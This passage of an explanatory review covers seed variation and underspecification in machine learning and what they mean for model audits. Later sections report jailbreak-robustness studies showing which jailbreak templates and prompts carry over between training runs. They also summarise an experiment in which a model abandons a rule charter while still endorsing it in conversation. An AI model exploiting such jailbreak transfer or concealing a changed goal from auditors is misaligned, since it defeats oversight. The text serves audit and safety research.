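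Singh and Castillo also derived the lowest average self-consistency possible for a collection of models with a given average error. For a large collection with an error of 30%, the minimum is about 58%. Models come close to this minimum when their errors are spread evenly over all cases, and stay well above it when they make mistakes on the same people, as the 78 rules did. The extra requirements may also have raised agreement by excluding unusual rules. Singh and Castillo searched for fair models, not the most different ones, so 91% agreement does not rule out a similarly accurate rule that would reverse many more predictions.

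Correcting models after training can also reduce disagreement. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, repeatedly took the pairs of models that differed most and corrected whichever model in each pair did worse on the disputed cases. In a collection of 25 good models for COMPAS, this removed more than 99% of the disagreement and lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The corrected predictions may be a better basis for decisions, but they are no longer a sample of what the original recipes produce.

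Typical disagreement matters most for an unlearning audit, which tests whether a model looks like one that retraining would plausibly have produced. A person who contests a decision may care more about possible disagreement, since even one equally accurate model with the opposite answer weakens the case for the decision. Possible disagreement also indicates how much freedom a developer has to choose a model that looks good in an audit without losing accuracy.

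### Stable averages and unstable answers

Jordan measured typical disagreement by training a nine-layer image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10 at each of four training lengths. Only the random choices varied between runs of the same length. One of the lengths was zero epochs, which leaves the network untrained and only able to guess.

| Epochs of training | Standard deviation of test accuracy (percentage points) | Gap between best and worst run (percentage points) |
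|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs, mean accuracy was 94.42%, and the best runs exceeded 95%. To test whether these runs had produced better models, Jordan split the 10,000 test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02% better than average on the second, and the single best run on the first half was no better than average on the second. Choosing a seed for its high test score therefore doesn't produce a better model. After four epochs, by contrast, runs that did well on one half also tended to do well on the other.

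Jordan's explanation is that fully trained networks make nearly independent errors. Let pᵢ be the share of runs that get image i wrong. If a run's result on each image were a separate toss of a biased coin, the variance of accuracy over n images would be

(1/n²) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points, close to the measured 0.149. For the four-epoch runs, it predicts 0.22, far below the measured 0.56. Errors on individual images in the 64-epoch runs show the same independence. Of these runs, 36.2% classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would classify both correctly, and 21.83% did.

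The small excess over the prediction shows how much the models differ in true accuracy, meaning accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images. Jordan proved that the variance of true accuracy is, on average, the measured variance minus the variance that independent errors would cause, apart from a factor very close to 1. The rounded figures above give a standard deviation of √(0.149² − 0.145²), or about 0.03 percentage points. Jordan's estimate is 0.033, compared with 0.52 after only four epochs of training.

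Two 64-epoch models are therefore almost equally accurate overall, but on the image that 36.2% of runs classify correctly, one model would be right and the other wrong in about 46% of pairs of runs.

The variation on individual images partly reflects real uncertainty. Networks like these are approximately *calibrated* across runs: of the images that 30–40% of runs label "cat", about 30–40% really are cats. For a yes-or-no task, Jordan proved that calibration makes the variance of test accuracy approximately

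error rate / (2 × number of test cases),

as long as true accuracy hardly varies. A classifier with a 10% error rate and 1,000 test cases would have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points between runs. The formula closely matched the measured variation on 511 yes-or-no tasks made from CIFAR-10.

Earlier work that Jordan cites used the same property to derive the rule of thumb that two runs disagree about as often as each is wrong. Summers and Dinneen's CIFAR-10 models fit this rule, with disagreement and error rates both close to 10%.

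Average accuracy is less stable on small sets. If errors are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on 100 typical CIFAR-10 test images would be about 1.45 percentage points, ten times the figure for all 10,000. Equally good retrained models could therefore get noticeably different scores on a forget set of that size. The variation would be larger if most of the images were difficult.

Unstable training is an exception to Jordan's finding. In 1,000 runs fine-tuning the language model BERT-Large to recognise paraphrases, true accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base. Runs also differ more in true accuracy when the test data are unlike the training data. Test scores may barely reflect instability. When Jordan doubled the best step size for CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy rose only from 0.148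 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy rose fivefold.

### Other datasets and fine-tuned models

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 networks on five datasets. In each group they varied the starting weights, the data order, the dropout choices or all three. On CIFAR-10, the groups' mean accuracies were 85.7–86.8%, with standard deviations of at most 0.5 percentage points. But ambiguity among the models close to the best in each group reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, an easier set of clothing images, it was usually below 20%.

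Having more equally accurate models did not necessarily mean more disagreement among them. On three datasets of numerical measurements, changing the data order usually produced more near-best models than changing the starting weights, but those models agreed with each other more often. Starting weights were the main source of disagreement on these datasets, while on images the sources of randomness differed much less in how much disagreement they caused. The earlier finding that every source of randomness has about the same effect may therefore not apply to small networks trained on tables of numbers. Apicella and colleagues also compared which parts of the input mattered most to each model, and found differences even between models that gave the same answer.

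Fine-tuned models can also keep steady scores while their answers change. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to pick the one statement out of three that correctly describes an image. With their original seed, raising the number of training examples from 2,000 to 2,600 seemed to cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.5%. They then repeated the training at four sizes with three new seeds each, and the mean error was 4.0–4.1% at every size. Within each size, the standard deviation of the error rate was at most 0.38 percentage points, and any two models disagreed on 16 to 32 of the 1,000 test items. The models disagreed less than their error rates would suggest because they shared many errors. The nine runs at three of the sizes all missed the same 18 items.

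In other cases, even the average score varies between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter language model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in the random seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on a test of mathematics, common sense and logic. The 7.7-point gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe that they tested, so they withdrew five earlier conclusions. The usual margin of error for a 1,000-question test, about 3.4 points, accounts only for the choice of questions, so it would not have revealed the problem.

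Part of the difference in scores came from the form of the answers, as the lowest-scoring model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. It also did much worse on logic. Other behaviour hardly differed, with all three models reasoning in Greek and the typical length of their reasoning ranging from 132 to 152 words across the models. An audit could have relied on any one of the three runs to check the language of reasoning, but not to check accuracy.

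Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a standard deviation of 4.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 27.7. Only one of their accuracy comparisons held up, a 6.9-point difference between training recipes, measured across 15 separately trained models.

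## What does a good test score leave undecided?

Developers usually judge a model by its score on *held-out* data, which comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. Two runs of a recipe can have the same held-out score and still behave very differently on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a recipe *underspecified* if it can return many models with about equally good held-out scores. These models belong to the recipe's Rashomon set. Underspecification is a problem when the models differ in behaviour that matters in use, because neither the recipe nor the held-out test favours the models that behave well. An arbitrary choice, such as the seed, then determines which model the developer gets.

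A held-out test detects overfitting but not underspecification. An overfitted model does worse on new examples from the same source because it has picked up accidental details of its training examples, whereas the models from an underspecified recipe all pass the test.

Underspecification also differs from a simple mismatch between the training data and the data a model is used on. For example, doctors sometimes draw ink marks around skin lesions they judge cancerous. A classifier trained on such photographs gets the best held-out score by relying on the ink, so every good run learns to rely on it and does worse on photographs without ink. In an underspecified problem, a model can get the best held-out score and also work well elsewhere, but only some runs produce such a model. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look for scores on the new data that vary widely between runs, not just a lower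 average.

### An epidemic forecast

A standard model of epidemics shows how this can happen even with two adjustable values. It divides a population of N people into S who can still catch the disease, I who are infected and R who have recovered:

dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days that a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost nobody has had the disease, so S is close to N and the second equation becomes approximately

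dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) I.

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. We can infer this rate from early case counts, but many pairs of β and D produce the same rate.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In all three cases, infections grow by about 10% a day in a population of one million. The full equations give a peak, as a share of the population, of 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀, where R₀ = βD is the average number of people each early case infects.

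| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth rate (β − 1/D) | R₀ | Most people infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.10 | 1.1 | 4,300 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 153,000 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 3 | 300,000 |

The largest peak is about 70 times the smallest. A forecaster could not choose among the three versions by testing them on held-out early case counts, because all three predict those counts equally well.

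D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to its early weeks. The model had exactly the right form, yet the predicted peak varied by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D from which the fitting program started. More early case counts would add little, but measuring how long patients stay infectious would determine D, and the growth rate would then determine β.

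### Stress tests on image classifiers

A *stress test* checks a particular behaviour that the held-out test does not cover. It may score the model separately on different groups of people, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one detail of an input to see whether the output changes. D'Amour and colleagues used the same recipe to train many models with different seeds, then gave every model the same stress tests.

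The image experiments used 50 runs of ResNet-50 and 30 of BiT, a larger classifier. The BiT runs all started from the same network, already trained on 300 million images, and differed only in fine-tuning. Most of the stress tests were distorted copies of the ordinary ImageNet test images. Another, ObjectNet, is a separate collection of images showing everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

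| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in percentage points) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation, in percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet images | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

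The spread between ResNet-50 runs was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. BiT was more accurate on every test, but its runs varied more than ResNet-50's when the contrast changed.

The spread on ObjectNet was larger than independent errors on individual images would produce, even though it looks small. On ordinary images, the spread was about what such errors would produce. This fits Jordan's finding that fully trained runs differ little in true accuracy except on data unlike the training data.

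In one of their smaller, medical experiments, D'Amour and colleagues tested ten classifiers for diabetic eye disease that differed only in their random weights at the start of fine-tuning. The test used 287 photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more between models on these photographs than on the 3,712 ordinary test images, and the smaller sample did not easily explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities for the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new camera.

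The evidence from ten classifiers of skin conditions was weaker. Their accuracies differed more on some skin types than overall, but the extra variation was statistically significant for only one type (p = 0.03). Because several skin types were tested, that one result is only suggestive.

### Stress tests on language models

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All runs began with the same pre-trained BERT and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small added output layer. On the ordinary test, MNLI, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs gave the same answer on 93.1% of examples on average.

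McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, a test that requires attention to grammar. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor, although both sentences contain the same words. A model can do well on MNLI by assuming that a sentence follows from another that contains the same words, but this shortcut fails on such cases. Scores on the HANS cases designed to expose the shortcut ranged from 5% to 55% (guessing would score 50%). When the two sentences only swapped subject and object, scores ranged from 0% to 66%. Scores on the other five main categories of HANS were reasonably consistent.

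The low and high scorers seem to be different kinds of model. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work that grouped the 100 models by whether a low-loss path connected their weights. The two groups nearly matched those given by scores on the shared-word cases. The models that relied on the shortcut were in a different low-loss region from those that used grammar.

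D'Amour and colleagues extended the experiment by pre-training a larger version of BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuning each result 20 times. The 100 models scored 83.4–84.4% on MNLI but again varied widely on HANS and most other stress tests. On many of these tests, models from the same pre-training run resembled each other, so an auditor who repeats only the fine-tuning will probably underestimate the spread.

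They also measured the correlation between each model's gender associations for professions and US employment statistics. In models fine-tuned to work out whom a pronoun refers to, this correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, although ordinary accuracy was 96.0–96.5%. Earlier researchers had found a range of 0.31 to 0.55 across quite different kinds of model. In models that rated the similarity of sentences, the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

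A model's score on one stress test is often a poor predictor of its score on another. Across the 100 language models, HANS scores had rank correlations between −0.1 and 0.2 with scores on each of 11 other stress tests. High correlations, around 0.8, appeared mainly between two versions of the same test. For the image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues could not distinguish the correlations between different distortions from zero. These figures compare runs of one recipe. Across different recipes, scores on many stress tests tend to rise with ordinary accuracy, so a good recipe may do well on several of them even if its best run on one test is only average on the next.

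### Newer and larger models

BERT and ResNet-50 are small and old by current standards. Newer experiments suggest that larger models vary less in whether they learn a common skill. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ten seeds of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes. Some of the smaller models never learned to continue a repeated sequence, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters, though at different points in training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the next-word predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. Agreement was weaker for rare words than for common ones.

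Using a larger model may not help when the training data fit two different rules. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to turn statements into questions, with 80 seeds for each setting. Every training example, such as "My unicorn does move" becoming "Does my unicorn move?", fitted both the correct rule of English grammar and a simpler rule based on word order. On new test sentences, a model following the grammar rule would score 100% and one following the word-order rule would score 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models each applied one rule consistently, and the seed affected which one.

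Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a more recent family of language models. They replaced part of the last layers with random weights and continued training, repeating this with 80 random seeds. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, formed two groups. One was near 0%, because those models did not answer in the required form, and the other was at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around 25% or higher. Training loss showed no such split, so a developer who watched only the loss would have missed the split in scores.

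Some recent results are much steadier:

- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32-billion-parameter models to write code, with three seeds per recipe. Accuracy had a standard deviation of at most about 0.5 percentage points, and the recipes differed by clearly more than this in how often their programs exceeded resource limits.
- *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated its experiments on political preferences with three seeds and found the same overall pattern each time.
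- *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful advice in a narrow area and measured harmful answers elsewhere. Changing the learning schedule made little difference.

Underspecification is therefore more severe for some behaviours than others. But testing three seeds gives only weak evidence that it is absent, because if a failure affects one training run in five, three seeds will miss it about half the time.

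The spread in a language model's scores may also come from the test. These models usually choose their words partly at random, so one checkpoint can score differently each time it is tested. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests had only 30 problems. An auditor needs to repeat such a test on each checkpoint before attributing a difference in scores to training.

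### When the data leave a motive undecided

A good test score can also leave a system's goal unclear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. No test with the coin in its usual place could have distinguished an agent that seeks the coin from one that seeks the location.

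Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, created a similar ambiguity in language models of up to 110 billion parameters, which had to choose which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained one version of the largest model on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit, and another on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the first model chose profit 92% of the time and the second followed the charter 90% of the time. This difference came from the earlier documents, not the seed, but an audit that tested only cases like the 8,192 examples could have missed it.

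Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases in which profit took priority over the charter. After this change, the charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so an auditor who only asked about its principles would probably not have noticed the change.

### Claims that one model beats another

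Seed variation also affects published comparisons, which often use one run of each method. Without accounting for seed variation, Christodoulou and colleagues estimated that 86% of the medical image classification papers they examined claimed that a method was superior when that claim had more than a 5% chance of being false. The figure was 53% for papers on segmentation, which means outlining an organ or tumour in an image.

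Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added seed variation to this calculation. For segmentation, the uncertainty in the difference between methods A and B becomes

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2rs_As_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B².

Here n is the number of test images, s is how much a method's score varies between images, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and δ is the standard deviation between seeds. A larger test set shrinks the first part of the formula but leaves the δ terms unchanged.

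The next table applies the formula with the values Sanchez and colleagues used, including a δ of one point on a 100-point scale. It gives the lead method A needs for the chance of a false claim to fall to 5%.

| Test images | Lead needed, ignoring seeds | Lead needed, including seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Unlimited | 0 points | 2.3 points |

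Under these assumptions, a one-point lead would have about a 24% chance of being false even with unlimited test images. For classification, Sanchez and colleagues found that even a six-point lead could be unreliable with fewer than 300 test cases.

These thresholds are probably too strict for large ordinary tests. The estimates of δ come from studies with at most a few hundred test cases, where independent errors can cause much of the variation between runs. Sanchez and colleagues also expect overall variation to fall on larger tests, but suggest variation within subgroups may remain substantial. The δ terms matter only for claims about recipes, not for a choice between two finished checkpoints.

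### Why matching accuracy is not enough

A reference model with the same test accuracy as the audited model may still differ from it on the property under audit. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether certain texts made a model associate professions with gender. The audited model's associations correlate at 0.6 with employment statistics. The auditor retrains without the texts, obtains the same accuracy and measures a correlation of 0.4. Removing the texts may have caused the drop, but D'Amour and colleagues saw correlations from 0.3 to 0.7 without changing the data.

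Choosing a reference model whose accuracy is closer to the audited model's would hardly help. In the experiments, the rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and the gender measure was only 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns. The auditor needs to know how much the audited property varies between training runs.

The same problem affects audits of why a model makes its decisions. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 small networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the starting weights. Models with similar accuracy often differed in which facts about a person seemed to matter most. Averaging several models made the explanations more consistent, but the averaged explanation may not describe the single model a bank uses.

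### How far a stricter specification goes

A developer can reply that underspecification is a reason to add more tests or constraints, since each one rules out some models. More than one model can remain, as long as they all agree on the property under audit.

D'Amour and colleagues favour this approach and argue that it need not reduce accuracy on the ordinary test. In one of their experiments, models from different training runs predicted kidney injury from hospital records but differed in how much they relied on the time of day when staff ordered blood tests. A model trained without the time of day did equally well on the ordinary test. Selecting one model can also work better than averaging many. On pixelated images, the best single ResNet-50 beat the combined predictions of all 50 models.

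But selecting on many properties soon requires many training runs, because the stress tests are so weakly related. If half of all runs pass each of ten unrelated tests, only about one run in 1,000 will pass all ten.

Training on the requirements avoids much of this drawback, but models may not learn the ones that the examples leave out. In another experiment by Baines and colleagues, the early documents covered all seven of the charter's rules, but the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five. The largest model learned those five fully and followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Even when the training data consistently favour one rule, some runs may learn another. Zhao and colleagues tried a training set in which every sentence that distinguished between the rules favoured English grammar, and some runs still learned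 the word-order rule.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, calculate how much testing would show that a model also meets requirements it did not train on. They define a requirement as a measure of loss, a set of situations and an acceptable limit, and imagine a large population of requirements from which a tester can sample. A model's violation of a requirement is the amount by which its average loss exceeds the limit, squared. To estimate the difference in average violation between the population and the training requirements to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, their simplest method needs

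N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² new requirements,

with 1/ε examples for each, both rounded up. (This δ is a probability of error, not a spread between seeds.) With losses between 0 and 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 3,506 new requirements. The method also samples from the training requirements, which brings the total to 70,120 examples.

The theorem holds regardless of the model's complexity, so it applies to neural networks of any size. However, it covers only the kinds of requirements represented in the population, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose a population that captures what people want. It also applies to one finished model, so a new run of the same training recipe would need its own evaluation.

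## Does a safety result for one model hold for another run of the same recipe?

Language models trained with the same recipe, including the same safety training, tend to fail a safety test about equally often but on noticeably different prompts. Chang and colleagues measured this in October 2026 with 150 models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested whether a second pre-training run on the same data would be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks as the first.

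### The models and the test

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. In post-training, developers fine-tune it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Chang and colleagues took 75 pre-trained models from DataDecide, a public collection, using three runs with different seeds for each of 25 datasets. Each model has one billion parameters (weights). The runs share an architecture, so each dataset amounts to one recipe. The researchers then post-trained each model twice, changing only the order of the examples.

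Each of the resulting 150 models answered each of 3,212 prompts 20 times, giving about 9.6 million responses. Every prompt combined a harmful request with a jailbreak from a public test collection. WildGuard, a language model trained to classify such responses, labelled each response as a refusal or not. A model's failure rate on a prompt is the share of its coherent responses that were not refusals.

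Chang and colleagues compared which prompts two models fail on by calculating the correlation between the models' failure rates across all the prompts. The correlation is 1 if the rates rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of a failure rate. If a model fails on a prompt half the time, 20 responses may well contain 8 failures in one test and 12 in the next. Even two identical models would then have a correlation below 1. The researchers corrected for this with a method that the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904:

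1. Split each model's responses to every prompt into two halves, and calculate the correlation r between the failure rates in the two halves.
2. Ten responses are noisier than 20, so convert r into the value expected for 20 responses, ρ = 2r/(1 + r). This is the model's *reliability*, the correlation expected if someone repeated the whole test on the same model.
3. Divide the measured correlation between models a and b by √(ρₐρ_b).

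For example, a correlation of 0.896 between the halves, which was typical for 12 models trained on one of the datasets, gives a reliability of about 0.945. Among these models, those that shared a pre-training run had a measured correlation of 0.930, and dividing by the reliability raises it to about 0.984. The same correction raises the correlation between models from different runs from 0.767 to 0.811. Noise therefore explains most of the apparent disagreement between models from the same run, but only a small part of the disagreement between models from different runs.

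### Which prompts a model fails on

| How the two models differ | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training repeated with the same seed* | 0.9999 |
| Different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Pre-training repeated with the same seed* | 0.844 |
| Different pre-training seed | 0.811 |
| Different pre-training seed and dataset | 0.779 |
| Same pre-training run, different safety data* | 0.558 |

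\* Measured on one dataset. The other rows are averages over all 25.

A new pre-training seed lowered the correlation by 0.173. Changing the dataset as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets, but the further drop was much larger, at 0.146, for one dataset that kept only the top 3% of documents according to an automatic quality filter.

Some requests and jailbreaks are harder for all models to refuse, which raises every correlation in the table. Chang and colleagues could estimate and subtract these shared effects for 1,212 prompts. The adjusted failure rates had a correlation of 0.946 between models from the same run, but only 0.421 between models from different runs of the same recipe.

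Reusing the seed made runs only slightly more alike. The researchers pre-trained one model twice more with the same seed, starting weights and data order. In a separate check of three such runs, the weights already differed after the first step. By the end of training, the repeated runs were about 94% as far apart as runs with different seeds. Their failures matched only slightly better than those of any two runs of the recipe.

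Repeating only the post-training gave almost exactly the same behaviour, even though the researchers changed how they divided the work among GPUs. In this experiment, post-training was much more repeatable than pre-training. A developer who wants a later model to fail on the same prompts should keep the pre-trained checkpoint, since the seed alone will not reproduce it.

One internal signal explains part of the difference between runs. Earlier research had linked refusal to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. For each prompt, Chang and colleagues set how far one model's activations pointed in that direction to the value from another run. In 12 tests on models from one dataset, this closed about half the gap between the correlation across runs and the correlation within a run.

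### What carries over to a new run

One part of the test used 91 jailbreak templates, standard texts that can be combined with different requests. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pre-training run, but in 27% of pairs from different runs of the same recipe. When one template's success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than another's on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different run and 2.2% of the time on a model from the same run.

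Results for individual prompts carried over better than rankings did. Of the prompts that made one model fail at least 90% of the time, 75.0% did the same to another model from the same run, and 60.9% did the same to a model from another run of the recipe. Only about 0.2% of prompts made one model fail at least 90% of the time and a model from another run fail at most 10% of the time.

Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that most often made each model fail. A model from another run of the same recipe failed on those prompts 93.1% as often as the first model did. To keep chance failures from distorting this figure, they chose the prompts using half of the first model's responses and measured its failure rate on the other half.

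Old prompts are therefore still useful for testing a new model, but they can make it look safer than it is. Suppose a developer collects the prompts that most often make a model fail, retrains the model with the same recipe and tests the new model on the same prompts. On these figures, the new model would fail about 7% less often than the old one, even if the two were equally safe overall, because the prompts were chosen for how well they worked on the old model. Searching the new model for its own failures would avoid this bias.

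### How often models fail

The dataset seems to affect how often a model fails more than which prompts it fails on. After correcting for the judge's errors, Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in average failure rates to the dataset, 32% to the pre-training run and 19% to the post-training seed. These shares are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the dataset's share is 12% to 70%, and with a different automatic judge the shares were 23% for the dataset, 49% for the pre-training run and 28% for the post-training seed.

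The uncertainty about the shares does not remove the problem for anyone who tests a single model. Before correction for judge errors, the standard deviations were 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between pre-training runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. If an auditor tests n pre-training runs of a recipe, each with m post-training seeds, the standard error of the recipe's average failure rate is

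SE = √(2.7²/n + 2.1²/(nm)).

With one model, this is about 3.4 points, nearly as large as the typical difference between datasets. Chang and colleagues compared every pair of datasets using one model from each. In 23.4% of these comparisons, the two datasets ranked in the opposite order from their six-model averages, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Adding pre-training runs reduces the standard error more than adding post-training seeds. The standard error is 2.9 points with four post-trained versions of one pre-training run, 2.4 with two pre-training runs that have one version each, and 2.0 with three such runs. Reducing it to one point would take 12 pre-training runs with one version each.

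Two models with the same failure rate may also fail in different ways. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause misbehaviour outside the subject of the training data. Some of the resulting models misbehaved at the same overall rate but in different ways.

### How reliable are these measurements?

The automatic judge, WildGuard, caught nearly all the failures but also counted many refusals as failures. In a sample of 383 responses from the 150 models, it labeled 54.9% as failures, while two of the study's authors labeled 29.7% as failures. Correcting for these errors lowers the average failure rate over all models from 52.8% to 27.8%.

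Such errors could also exaggerate the difference between runs. Models from the same run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both and raise their correlation. To check this, the two authors labelled 1,200 responses from four models without seeing the judge's labels. Without the noise correction, the correlation was higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs by 0.156 using the human labels (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.294) and by 0.203 using the judge's. The judge's errors are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the true size of the difference is uncertain.

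All the models came from the DataDecide family and had at most one billion parameters, because repeated pre-training is much more expensive for larger models. For non-refusals, the difference between the same-run and different-run correlations was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at one billion. For harmful responses, the difference grew from 0.064 at the smallest size to 0.165 at the largest, so the results don't show that larger models are more consistent. Neither trend is a good basis for predictions about today's leading models, which are far larger.

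The finding that the run matters more than the data applies only to pre-training data. When Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples used in post-training, models from the same pre-training run correlated at 0.558, well below the correlation between different runs with the same safety data. The average failure rate also fell from 49% to 25%. Most of the drop in correlation came from prompts in one test collection, WildJailbreak, whose training examples were part of the original safety data.

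### Repeated fine-tuning

Safety scores can also vary when every run starts from the same pre-trained model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model and a seven-billion-parameter model on two ordinary instruction datasets, using five seeds for each combination. They used versions of the datasets without safety-related questions, then measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each fine-tuned model fulfilled.

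In the most extreme case, the smaller model fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the requests after four epochs, depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests. Some of this difference may come from the test, because the models chose their words partly at random. But scores also differed between seeds when Fraser and colleagues turned this randomness off.

Fine-tuning on these datasets substantially increased harmfulness in every case, so the main conclusion did not depend on the seed. Smaller effects were less certain. Making the smaller model's choice of words more random raised its average harmfulness, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a researcher with only one fine-tuned model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

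### Is it enough to test the deployed model?

A developer might object that users only interact with the deployed checkpoint, so if an auditor has tested that checkpoint, it does not matter how models from other runs would have behaved.

This is a good answer when the claim is only about the tested model, as with the hospital that tests the model it has installed. The auditor still has to sample enough responses, and the result covers only the kinds of prompts in the test. The company can then copy the weights to any number of computers without a new audit for each copy.

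The auditor also needs to know that the deployed model is the one that was tested. Comparing the weights is the simplest check, but outsiders often have no access to them. Chang and colleagues found that they could use failure rates on 50 random prompts to match a model to another from the same pre-training run, picking the right run out of 75 in 98% of cases. This test can miss changes made in post-training, since two models from the same run can match even if their post-training differed. After a change of safety data, 50 prompts identified the run only 14% of the time.

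Auditors often also claim that certain data made a model safer, that a training method works, or that the next version will be safe too. The objection does not apply to these claims, because they are about models other than the one tested.

#### Claims about data

To claim that a dataset makes models safer, a developer needs to show that the difference in safety between datasets is larger than the variation between runs. *No Safe Dose* (2026) did this for image generators by training five models on data with 1.21% unsafe images and five on data with none. The first group produced unsafe images 21.5–22.1% of the time and the second 16.7–18.8% (95% confidence intervals). The training seed accounted for 6% of the variance in the first group and 55% in the second, so how much the seed mattered depended on the data.

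The interval for the second group is probably too narrow. Its width fits 25 independent measurements, but the measurements came from only five training runs, each tested five times. Treating each run as one observation would give an interval of roughly 15–20%, which is still below the first group's, so the conclusion holds.

Some changes to training data have effects large enough to see even when other scores vary between seeds. In *ufakzeka-1*, three seeds of one recipe scored between 75.2 and 81.2 for helpfulness, almost the whole range of the project's last 14 checkpoints from various recipes. But when the developer added a missing type of example to the data, correct refusals of one kind of request rose from 34 to 64 out of 64 and stayed at 64 across seeds.

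#### Claims about a training method

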